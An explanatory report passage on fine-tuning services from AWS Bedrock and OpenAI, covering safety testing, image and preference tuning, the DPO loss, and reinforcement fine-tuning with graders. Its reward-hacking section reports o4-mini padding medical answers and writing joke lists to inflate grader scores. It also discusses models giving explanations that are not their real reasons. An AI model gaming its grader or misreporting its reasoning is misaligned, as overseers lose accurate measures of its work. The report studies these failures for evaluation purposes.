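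While the service was running, a customer could have tested how tuning affected Haiku's safety. The customer would have tuned Haiku on a harmless file, such as the insurer's claims, and perhaps also on a file with a few harmful examples, then sent the same unseen harmful requests to the tuned and untuned models. Both models would have needed identical standing instructions, because otherwise a change in instructions could explain a change in safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) used this control in its tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The customer would also have needed to check accuracy on its own task, since a useless model that refuses every request would pass the safety test.

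A safety test needs several answers to each request, because the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran its tests five times on each model after every epoch. Tuning an open Mistral model on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, increased both the average toxicity of its harmful responses and the variation between them. A test also needs many requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to 300 independent requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

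Such a test could show whether the refusals had survived, but not whether Anthropic's technique had preserved them. If Bedrock rejected the file with harmful examples, the refusals would have survived because of the data screen. Isolating the technique's effect would require tuning a second Haiku on the same data by an ordinary method, which only Anthropic could arrange. According to AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob*, Bedrock returns the validation loss and some of the model's outputs after a job, and neither measures harmfulness.

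### Retirement

Amazon moved Claude 3 Haiku to Legacy status in Oregon on 10 March 2026 and removed it there on 10 September. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers cannot start new tuning jobs on a Legacy model, so fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku was generally available to them for about sixteen months.

Customers who already had a tuned model could keep running it on capacity reserved before March, but they could not reserve more. Under AWS's general rules, they could also set up a new pay-per-use deployment of an existing tuned model. From 10 June they could expect higher prices, set by Anthropic, and could lose access if they sent no requests for 15 days. AWS urged customers to move their tuned deployments to another model before September, after which requests would fail unless the customer had a private arrangement with the provider.

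Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku available longer than Anthropic did. Anthropic retired the model from its own platforms on 20 April 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Six other Bedrock regions kept the untuned model for longer, with removal due on 13 November, or 27 November in Canada, but none of them had offered tuning. Outsiders can therefore no longer run the safety test without a private arrangement. Anthropic still could, because it has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models.

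If the insurer had tuned Haiku, it would still have its training file and its held-back claims, but it would have to start again from another base model. Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model on AWS's list of tunable models in late July 2026, more than four months after Amazon stopped accepting new tuning jobs on it. The rest were Amazon's own models and Meta's Llama models. The list did not include Claude Haiku 4.5, which launched on Bedrock in October 2025, according to AWS's *Claude Haiku 4.5*.

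Two other pages mention tuning later Haiku models, but neither is good evidence that Bedrock offers it. The sample code in *Finetuning Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock* (Hershey, 2024), an Anthropic tutorial, names Haiku 4.5 as the base model. That model did not exist when the tutorial was published, and the title and text still refer to Claude 3 Haiku, so someone probably updated the model name without checking whether tuning worked. AWS Fundamentals, an independent site, reproduces an AWS quota for tuning jobs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which, like Haiku 4.5, is not on AWS's list. Amazon may have prepared that service without releasing it, or offered it only to selected customers.

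*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes two services the companies have since added, both launched on 2 December 2026. One runs Claude models inside customers' own data centres, and the other, still in preview at launch, is for building agents. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) presents a newer small model that Anthropic now sells for classification and similar repetitive work. Unless Amazon has added a Claude model to its fine-tuning list since July, an insurer that wants Claude to sort its claims has to put its rules and examples in the prompt.

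## GPT-4o in late 2024: training on images and on preferred answers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI let customers tune a model on images. It opened GPT-4o to image tuning on 1 October 2024 and added preference tuning for the same version of the model on 17 December. With both, the insurer could train the model on its photographs and on its managers' opinions about which of two letters was better.

### Images in the training file

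An image example differs from a text example only in its input. In a sample from OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), the user asks what cheese a picture shows, the file gives the picture's web address, and the reply to learn is the single word "Danbo". The input $x$ now includes the picture, which the model reads as a series of tokens, but the loss is the same as in ordinary supervised tuning and still sums over only the words of the reply. In Microsoft's version, replies cannot contain pictures, so a customer could not teach GPT-4o to draw, according to Muralidharan's *Announcing New Fine-Tuning Capabilities with Images on Azure OpenAI Service* (2024).

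On Azure, a file could hold 50,000 examples with up to 64 images each. A low-detail setting counted every image as 85 tokens but shrank it to 512 by 512 pixels, which might erase a small patch of rust. At 85 tokens each, one photograph for each of five thousand claims would add 425,000 tokens to a pass through the file, or about $11 at OpenAI's price of $25 per million.

OpenAI said that 100 images could be enough to improve the model, and its main evidence came from Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company that makes its own maps of Southeast Asia. Grab wanted GPT-4o to match speed-limit signs in street photographs to the right roads on a map, which is hard where one road runs above another. OpenAI's *Grab builds smarter maps for Southeast Asia with vision fine-tuning* reports that accuracy rose from 67% to 80% after two rounds of tuning on 100 cases. The launch announcement gives this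 gain as 13%, but it is 13 percentage points. Lane-counting accuracy rose by 20%, which may also mean percentage points. OpenAI did not give the number of test cases. Grab tried various training settings, and if it chose among them by their scores on the same test cases, the final score somewhat overstates the model's accuracy.

Automat, which automates office work, got a much larger gain. It trained GPT-4o on screenshots to find the button or field that matched a written description, and its software agent's success rate rose from 16.60% to 61.67%. The untuned model was evidently poor at this. A reply from OpenAI's side in the developer forum thread *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* conceded that OpenAI's models "aren't great at spatial reasoning" but said image tuning had improved them dramatically. Automat also tuned GPT-4o on 200 images of insurance documents, and its F1 score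 for extracting information rose by only 7%. Coframe, which generates new sections for existing websites, reported a 26% improvement in consistent style and correct layout.

OpenAI compared each tuned model only with untuned GPT-4o. It did not report how the untuned model scored with a few labelled images in its prompt, so prompting alone might have produced part of each gain.

In the notation of the first section, image tuning allowed the dataset $d$ to include images but did not change the base model or the signal. GPT-4o could already accept images in prompts, but customers had not been able to train it on them. The new models in $M$ are most valuable for tasks where a written description cannot easily replace the image. The insurer could have paid its adjusters to describe the rust in every photograph, but Automat would have found it harder to describe the position of every button on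 a screen well enough to teach a model to find it.

### What OpenAI kept out of the pictures

OpenAI excluded pictures of people and faces, including children, and pictures of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, a thread on the same forum, the user wguo6358 complained that OpenAI kept rejecting photographs of industrial settings. An OpenAI employee replied that faces were not allowed and that even cartoon characters counted as people, because a customer could "enable some pretty problematic use cases" with them. Customers at a high enough "trust tier" could train on pictures of people, so the modifications available depended on the customer as well as the service.

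For the insurer, the rule would remove most photographs of injuries and any picture of a damaged car with its driver beside it. OpenAI skipped such examples and trained on the rest, although an outright violation could block the whole file. A job could therefore succeed even if the remaining examples were skewed. If drivers tend to appear in photographs taken at the roadside, the model would learn mainly from pictures taken later, at home or in a garage.

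The screen also made mistakes. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer reported losing 1,730 of 9,443 examples, although nearly all of the pictures showed plants. The OpenAI employee acknowledged that the system sometimes blocked images wrongly. He also said OpenAI had at first kept its error messages deliberately vague to prevent abuse, which made it hard for honest customers to tell what had gone wrong.

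OpenAI's ban on all faces is crude, but it meant the company did not have to work out what each pairing of picture and text would teach a model. A file of thousands of strangers' photographs paired with names could train a model to identify people, even though each photograph and each name is harmless on its own. Checking the pictures and the words separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's general tools for checking images were also narrower than those for text. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a moderation model released five days before image tuning. The model could check images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but it checked only text for hate, harassment, advice on committing crimes and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI listed the same gaps in November 2026. These gaps are only indirect evidence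 about the tuning screen, which must have used something more, because the public model does not flag faces or CAPTCHAs.

Later research suggests that judging words and pictures together is hard. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a test from harmless images and harmless captions that become harmful in combination. One image shows banknotes coming out of a small machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks", which together suggest counterfeiting. An open model described both parts correctly but still judged the combination harmless. On a scale where guessing scores about 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100, six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3 when asked for a direct judgement, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.1. The open models scored 17.5 points higher on average when the prompt made them describe the image and the text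 separately first.

Images can also be harmful in combination, and an example with 64 images contains 2,016 possible pairs. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) presents a screen trained to detect harmful combinations of images, which still misclassified about one case in eleven. Google's open image screen, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), does not cover conversations that mix text and images, which is the form training examples take. OpenAI's screen in 2024 probably missed many harmful combinations, since the models available then were weaker.

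### Deriving the preference loss

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. OpenAI's service uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For example, the insurer might have two letters refusing the same claim, one of which a manager prefers. The claim is $x$, the preferred letter is $y_w$ and the rejected letter is $y_l$.

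DPO starts from an assumption about the manager. Each letter has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that the manager prefers one letter depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the preferred letter's lead grows.

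The aim is a tuned model $\pi$ that writes high-scoring letters without moving far from the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the tuned model's letters. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's letters, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

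This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$. The best tuned model is therefore the base model with the probability of every letter multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

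Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible letter. But the score can be written in terms of the model. Let $\rho(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ be a letter's log-ratio, which is positive if the tuned model is more likely than the base model to write that letter. For the best tuned model, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

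Both letters answer the same claim, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the formula for the manager's choice, and taking the negative logarithm as before, gives the loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Older methods trained a separate model to score answers, then used those scores for reinforcement learning. DPO needs only the answer pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to those answers, so a provider can easily add it to a service already built for supervised tuning.

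### A worked example

Before training, the tuned model is the same as the base model, so both log-ratios are 0, the implied preference is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred letter and −1 for the rejected one. The model now gives the preferred letter about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected letter about 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, the implied preference is σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574 ≈ 0.55.

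The loss has fallen only a little, so training continues to widen the gap between the two log-ratios. The gap would have to grow from 3 to about 22 for the implied preference to reach 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 3 would already give an implied preference of 0.953 and a loss of 0.05, leaving little loss to reduce. This is why a low $\beta$ lets the model move further from the base.

OpenAI lets customers set $\beta$ anywhere from 0 to 2 or leave the choice to the platform. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends starting at about 1 but uses 0.1 in its own demonstration, while Microsoft (2024) gave 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range.

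### What the insurer can say with pairs

At launch, OpenAI (2024) recommended the method for tasks where "better" is a matter of judgement, such as summaries and creative writing, and charged the same price per training token as for supervised tuning. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred answer, all as text, and the two answers must come at the end of the conversation. The insurer therefore could not include photographs in its pairs, but it could train on photographs first and then, if OpenAI accepted the resulting model as a starting point, on pairs of letters.

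An example answer shows the model one good letter, but not which features made it good or what the adjuster would have objected to in another draft. Two letters may refuse the same claim for the same reason but differ in whether they apologize, whether they say the damage is older than the accident or only appears to be, or whether they take three sentences or twelve. A manager can say which letter is better without writing anything. That preference might be "shorter than this" or "more cautious than that", which a single example letter can't show.

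If both letters open with the same forty words, the model gives those words the same probabilities in each letter, so they cancel exactly in the margin and the loss depends only on what comes after. Supervised tuning would instead include forty loss terms for the opening.

A pair still doesn't show which difference between the two answers matters. In the sample pair from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives a forecast with high and low temperatures, and the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. The preferred answer is more precise, more useful and about three times as long. If the managers' favourite letters are usually the longer ones, the insurer may get a model that pads its letters. To prevent this, the insurer would need some pairs in which the shorter letter is preferred.

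OpenAI's published customer result for preference tuning concerns content more than tone. Rogo AI makes an assistant that breaks financial analysts' questions into smaller ones. After supervised tuning, the assistant still missed relevant measures, such as annual recurring revenue when an analyst asked how fast a company was growing. Preference tuning fixed this and raised accuracy from 75% for the base model to over 80%. OpenAI gave no score for the supervised model, so the gain over supervised tuning alone is unknown.

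### New behaviour or a cheaper way to ask for it

With unlimited data, preference pairs would add little to $M$. A customer could train the base model to reproduce a very large number of answers from any preference-tuned model, and the result would behave in much the same way, but the customer would need to have those answers first.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how much this matters by counting bold headings in the answers of a small Llama model. Untrained, the model wrote 5.9 headings per answer. They then trained it in several ways:

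| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| Example answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Example answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Pairs preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Pairs preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairs with 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Supervised training on answers with three headings taught the model to write fewer headings, while preference pairs that favored three headings over two taught it to write more. After training on the pairs, it went far beyond any example in the file and turned nearly every word into a heading. A customer who wanted 81 headings could presumably have got them by writing examples with that many, so the pairs mainly saved work. An insurer that uses pairs to get slightly more cautious letters could likewise end up with far more caution than it wants.

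Their second experiment is closer to a case of new ability. They trained a larger Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller one, so the training data contained no answers better than the larger model could already produce. Its average score on eight tests rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3. Supervised training on the same preferred answers, which gave the model nothing better to imitate, lowered the average to 62.7.

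OpenAI's own demonstration is consistent with the view that DPO mainly makes a model favour behaviour it can already produce. It used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 pairs of customer-service replies, one gushing and one curt, and tuned the same model on 400 of them. A grading model's average rating for enthusiasm rose from about 2.5 to 3.0 out of 4. GPT-4.1 mini could already write gushing replies when instructed to, and tuning made that style its default. OpenAI also lists "learning completely new tasks" among the things DPO is not good for. For the insurer, pairs would mostly be an inexpensive way to choose among letters that GPT-4o could already write. Training in which the model tries its own answers and a grader scores them, which OpenAI sold later, would be better suited to extending what the model could do.

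### Screening a preference

A file of example answers contains texts that the customer wants the model to imitate, while half of the answers in a preference file are ones the model should avoid. Either text in a pair can be labelled as the preferred one. Swapping the labels in the worked example, without changing the texts, changes the margin from 0.3 to −0.3 and raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.85, and training then pushes the model in the opposite direction.

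Whether a preference pair is harmful can depend on which answer is marked as better. Suppose the prompt asks how to stage a car accident, and the two answers are a refusal and a set of instructions. If the refusal is preferred, the pair is safety training, but a screen that blocked any harmful text would reject it. If the instructions are preferred, the pair teaches the model to help stage accidents. A screen could handle this case by being stricter about preferred answers than rejected ones, but that would not be enough if both answers were acceptable. For example, an insurer could train a model to leave out the claimant's right to appeal by always preferring denial letters that don't mention it. An insurer that simply liked short letters might produce the same labels without intending that result. OpenAI's guide does not explain how the company screens pairs.

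Even a screen that interpreted every label correctly could not always predict the effect of training. Reversing the labels reversed the effect for headings, but not for mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*. In that study, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of worked solutions, where the preferred and rejected solutions could each be right or wrong. All four combinations raised the model's accuracy slightly, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones.

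The more serious failure arises because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 have the same gap as +2 and −1, and so the same loss of 0.55, but in the first case the preferred letter is less likely than before training. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and nothing in the pair determines which. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training small open models to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes", even though they had first trained the models on the preferred word, much as OpenAI advises customers to do with their preferred answers.

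They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse harmful requests more often, but its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, and making one less likely also made the other less likely. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. The insurer's two polite refusals of the same claim are similar to each other in the same way as these pairs of refusals. No pair marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal, so screening the data for reversed labels would have found none, but testing the finished model would have revealed the drop.

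OpenAI still tests models tuned on preference pairs in 13 safety categories, though few more customers will need these tests. Existing customers can start preference-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on 14 January, along with every model tuned from them, so a model trained on the last permitted day would run for about a week.

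## OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning of reasoning models

OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on 6 December 2024, eleven days before it released preference tuning. The customer supplies tasks and a *grader*, a rule, program or model that gives each answer a numerical score. The model writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards those that score highly, so the customer doesn't need to supply example answers or preference pairs. Amazon and Google, which later offered similar services, call the grader a reward function.

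OpenAI first offered RFT only through a research programme with limited places. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* reported that participants would try the service and give feedback before a public release in early 2025. OpenAI recommended the method for tasks where accuracy matters and a grader can easily check answers against correct ones, in fields such as law, health care and finance. The programme covered the o1 family of reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had not let customers tune such models before.

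### The rare-disease demonstration

OpenAI introduced the method in a livestream, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, that used a task from medical genetics. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and their partners in Germany had gone through hundreds of published case reports on rare genetic diseases and extracted each patient's symptoms and the mutated gene that caused them. Each of the about 1,100 training examples described one patient, including symptoms the patient did not have, which help rule out genes. The model had to list the genes that might be responsible, most likely first, and explain its choice. Only the grader had access to the correct gene.

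The grader gave a score of 1 if the correct gene came first in the list, about 0.7 if it came second, and lower scores, falling towards 0, if it came further down. OpenAI tuned o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of o1, and tested it on about 200 other cases. The tuned model put the correct gene first in 31% of them, compared with 17% for o1-mini before tuning and 25% for the full o1. According to The Decoder, the tuned model's list included the correct gene about 45% of the time.

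No gene was the correct answer in both the training and the validation data, so the model could not do well by memorising which symptoms belong to which gene. The improvement over untuned o1-mini is too large to put down to chance. The lead over o1 is weaker evidence, because six points on 200 cases is about twelve patients, a gap that chance could easily produce. OpenAI also did not compare the model with the software that geneticists already use, which normally works from a patient's DNA.

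An outside attempt at a similar task shows how a weak starting prompt can inflate such a gain. *Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) describes training an open Llama model on about 600 examples for about $50. The share of cases in which the model ranked the right gene first rose from 24% to 50%, level with a Llama model nine times its size. But in 36% of cases, the untuned model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before listing any genes. Telling it to reason in 200 words or fewer raised its score to 38% without training, more than half of the gain. OpenAI did not say how much work it had put into the prompt for untuned o1-mini.

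### The training loop

Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. It picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ, and it reasons afresh before each one.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The training software compares each score with the scores of the other answers.
4. The software adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
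5. The updated model moves on to the next prompts, and the process repeats, usually for several passes through the file.

In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer writes the score $r(x,y)$, which preference tuning inferred from a manager's choices. OpenAI has not said whether its RFT also penalises the model for moving far from the base model.

Because the model makes many attempts at each prompt, a small file can produce a lot of training data. OpenAI said in the livestream that a few dozen examples could be enough.

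### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader in OpenAI's *Graders* is a string check, which gives 1 if the answer equals or contains a reference text and 0 otherwise. This would suit the insurer's three queues, because a label such as "refuse" is either right or wrong.

A text-similarity grader gives partial credit for overlap with a reference answer, using measures such as ROUGE, on which SK Telecom's tuned Claude model had improved. It would give a low score to a correct explanation worded differently from the reference. A model grader avoids this problem by using a second OpenAI model, such as GPT-4.1 or o3, to score the answer by the customer's written instructions. The customer pays for the second model's tokens, and its scores can be wrong.

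Customers can also write a grader in Python. OpenAI runs the code for up to two minutes in an isolated environment with no internet access, and an answer scores 0 if the code fails. A multigrader combines the scores of several graders with a formula.

The insurer needs a combination. Suppose each line of its file holds a claim, the adjuster's decision and the policy clause that justified it, and the model must reply with a decision, a clause and an explanation in separate fields. One string check, $D$, compares the decision with the adjuster's, and another, $C$, compares the clause. A model grader, $E$, gives between 0 and 1 for how well the facts in the claim support the explanation. A short Python grader, $L$, limits the length:

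```python
def grade(sample, item):
    words = sample["output_json"]["explanation"].split()
    return 1.0 if len(words) <= 120 else 0.0
```

The multigrader then calculates

$$\text{score} = D \times L \times (0.5 + 0.2\,C + 0.3\,E)$$

An answer with the wrong decision scores 0, no matter how persuasive its explanation is. An answer with the right decision but the wrong clause and a worthless explanation scores 0.5, and a fully correct answer scores 1.

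The grader would still have a weakness if nine in ten of the old claims ended in payment, because a model that always approved payment would get the decision right 90% of the time. OpenAI advises customers to balance such data or give rarer cases more weight. It also suggests having experts rank some answers, then checking that a model grader puts them in the same order.

OpenAI recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, instead of pass or fail. The Llama experiment only partly supports this. Giving partial credit when the right gene appeared lower in the list did not significantly change how often the model ranked it first, but it did help the model place it in the top five.

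### A group-relative update

An example is the claim from the first section in which a photograph shows rust in a dent, except that here the file describes the rust in words. The model writes four answers. One refuses the claim under the right clause and explains why, so it scores 1. Another pays the claim and scores 0. A third refuses it but cites the wrong clause and gives a useless explanation, so it scores 0.5. The last sends the claim for investigation and scores 0.

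The mean of the four scores is 0.375. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the mean of its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, right clause, good explanation | 1 | 0.625 |
| Pays | 0 | −0.375 |
| Refuses, wrong clause, useless explanation | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Investigates | 0 | −0.375 |

The software then adjusts the weights to increase $\sum_i A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$, where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$, including the reasoning before it. This reinforces the best answer five times as strongly as the mediocre refusal and makes the two wrong decisions less likely. The mediocre refusal has a positive advantage only because the wrong decisions lowered the mean. If the other three answers had all scored 1, the mean would have been 0.875 and the refusal's advantage −0.375.

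All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so if the final decision is right, training reinforces a mistake in the reasoning as much as the sound steps around it. Over many attempts, steps that help should turn up more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a talk published in July 2026, Zi and Hang of OpenAI's fine-tuning team use the term *credit assignment* for working out which tokens led to a good result.

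This calculation illustrates the general method and comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published and the Llama experiment used. DeepSeek's version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is about 0.41 here. OpenAI has not disclosed its own update rule. In December 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* noted the lack of technical detail and quoted John Allard, an OpenAI engineer, as saying that customers would use the same training algorithms as the o1 models. OpenAI later described the service in equally general terms, as sampling many answers and nudging the model towards the best.

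If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a grader gives only pass or fail and the model passes 1% of the time, all four answers will fail in about 96% of groups (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* therefore tells customers to choose a task the model already solves occasionally, and warns that RFT is no use if the model always gets the lowest or the highest possible score.

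That advice fits poorly with the claim in the livestream that models would learn to reason "in entirely new ways". RFT takes successes that the model already reaches by chance and makes them common. The tuned model can still go well beyond what the base model usually does, because each update changes which answers the model is likely to try next.

### Specifying a goal

Supervised tuning would have taught the insurer's model to imitate its adjusters' explanations, including their gaps. RFT needs only the decisions and clauses, so the insurer can train on every old claim, though it still has to treat the adjusters' decisions as correct.

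With RFT, the training file no longer shows what the model will learn. The insurer's supervised file would contain thousands of answers like those the tuned model would later write, but the RFT file contains no explanations. How the tuned model explains a refusal will depend on which explanations it happens to generate during training and which ones the grader rewards, so nobody can read them until the model has written them.

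In the notation of the first section, the signal $s$ is now a rule for scoring texts rather than a text, and $M$ now includes models whose answers the customer could not have written. As with preference pairs, supervised tuning could in principle produce the same model, but someone would first have to write the answers and the reasoning. The same file can also produce very different models with different graders. If the insurer keeps its claims but uses a grader that gives 1 for every refusal, it will get a model that refuses everything.

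### Reward hacking

A model can also raise its score without getting better at the task, which is called *reward hacking*, or grader hacking in some of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a harmless example. OpenAI tuned o4-mini on 100 questions about medical cases, each of which called for a single phrase such as "aspirin". GPT-4.1 graded the answers by adding up points, such as 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for naming a disease of the same family, and 0.15 for sharing part of a term.

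The model learned to pad its answers. Where the reference answer was "aspirin", it gave the dose, said to chew the tablet at once and added a second drug. Points were summed across the criteria and a longer answer had more chances to earn them, so scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points with no improvement in clinical accuracy. The prompt had told the model to answer with exactly one phrase, but the grader did not enforce this.

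OpenAI then wrote a stricter grader that rated the clinical similarity of each answer on a six-level scale. After training with it, the model averaged 71.9 on 100 held-back questions, compared with 66.7 for untuned o4-mini, though its answers still contained some padding. All three test runs of the tuned model scored higher than all three of the untuned one. But these scores came from the same grader used in training, which OpenAI had checked with another model, o3, instead of with doctors. The tuned model barely improved on OpenAI's earlier measure, which compared the words of the answers.

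Reward hacking can be hard to detect from scores alone. Microsoft tells customers to suspect it when the scores on training and validation data diverge. That would catch a model that had memorised its training prompts, but some tricks work just as well on new prompts, so both scores would rise together. For example, if the insurer's model grader favoured explanations that mentioned many facts, the model might learn to pad its answers with everything in the claim, up to the 120-word limit. To catch this, the insurer would have to read some answers or have its adjusters grade them.

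*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, written by a user of the service about a month after its public release, gives a second example, in which o4-mini was trained to write jokes. One model grader scored humour and another scored relevance to the topic. The jokes were not very funny and became crowded lists of references to the topic, apparently because the relevance grader gave such lists high scores. The overall score had risen only slightly, so training against a grader can change a model in unintended ways even without a large gain.

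### The customer's view of the reasoning

RFT trains the reasoning along with the answer, but OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning and the number of tokens it took. OpenAI does not pass the reasoning to the grader either, though it does pass other fields, including the answer's text and any requests to use software tools.

In the medical test, the average reasoning length rose from 424 tokens to 1,820. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so the tuned model's answers also cost more on average. OpenAI compared the reasoning summaries for one tumour-staging question and concluded that the tuned model had reasoned more carefully because it went through the staging rules one by one. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case and a summary may leave out what decided the answer.

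The insurer's model can therefore still explain a decision with reasons it did not use. Suppose the model has learned that claims from one district usually end in refusal. It could refuse a claim for that reason, write a convincing paragraph about rust and get a full score. Like the loss in supervised tuning, the score does not measure whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

### Release on o4-mini

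OpenAI opened RFT to customers in May 2025, for o4-mini only. Sharma announced that only "verified organizations" could use it. According to the hands-on account, someone from the organisation had to upload photos of an identity document and their own face, and approval was immediate. A developer who replied to Sharma thought handing over a government ID was too risky. Verification gives OpenAI a real person to hold responsible for an account, but it doesn't show what that person intends to train.

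VentureBeat reported a price of $100 per hour of training, plus the usual token charges if OpenAI's models did the grading. Customers who shared their datasets with OpenAI paid half, and OpenAI said the data could help improve future models. Interconnects had suggested in December that customers' tasks would be valuable to OpenAI for this purpose, because its reasoning models had trained on too few kinds of task.

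The service had several limits at first. The model could only answer single prompts, not hold a conversation or act on an outside system. Customers could not combine RFT with supervised tuning, so the insurer could not first teach o4-mini its house style with examples. Even users in the highest tier could run only four jobs a day by default. A job with 14 training prompts took two hours, although its author estimated that the training itself needed about 20 minutes. Checks on the data and the finished model took up part of the remaining time.

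By default, OpenAI applied moderation to RFT jobs and tested the finished model against its usage policies. Customers can validate a grader before training to see whether the service will accept its format, but *Graders* mentions no safety review of what a grader rewards. OpenAI may do one without saying so.

Such a review would be difficult. The grader that gives 1 for every refusal needs only one line of code and contains no harmful text, and the claims in the file are ordinary. A reviewer who read both would still have to know that the insurer wanted a real decision-making system and not, say, deliberately bad answers for testing another model. A model grader is easier to read because its instructions are in plain language, but reward hacking can produce behaviour that nobody asked for even when the instructions are good.

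### What customers reported

VentureBeat listed results that OpenAI had published for its early customers:

| Customer | Task | Reported result | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | Accuracy up 39% | Not given |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians | Not given |
| Harvey | Finding passages to cite in legal documents | F1 up 20% | Not given |
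| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points more on complex cases | Not given |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment software | 12% improvement | Not given |
| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 of 90% | 86% |

Only SafetyKit's result comes with a starting score. Accordance's gain, which Sharma rounded to 40%, could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. Accordance also reported beating all leading models on tests of tax reasoning, which is more informative, although the list includes no scores for them. Ambience compared its tuned model with physicians, so its result shows that the model was good at medical coding but not how much tuning helped. Harvey's model matched GPT-4o's accuracy and answered faster.

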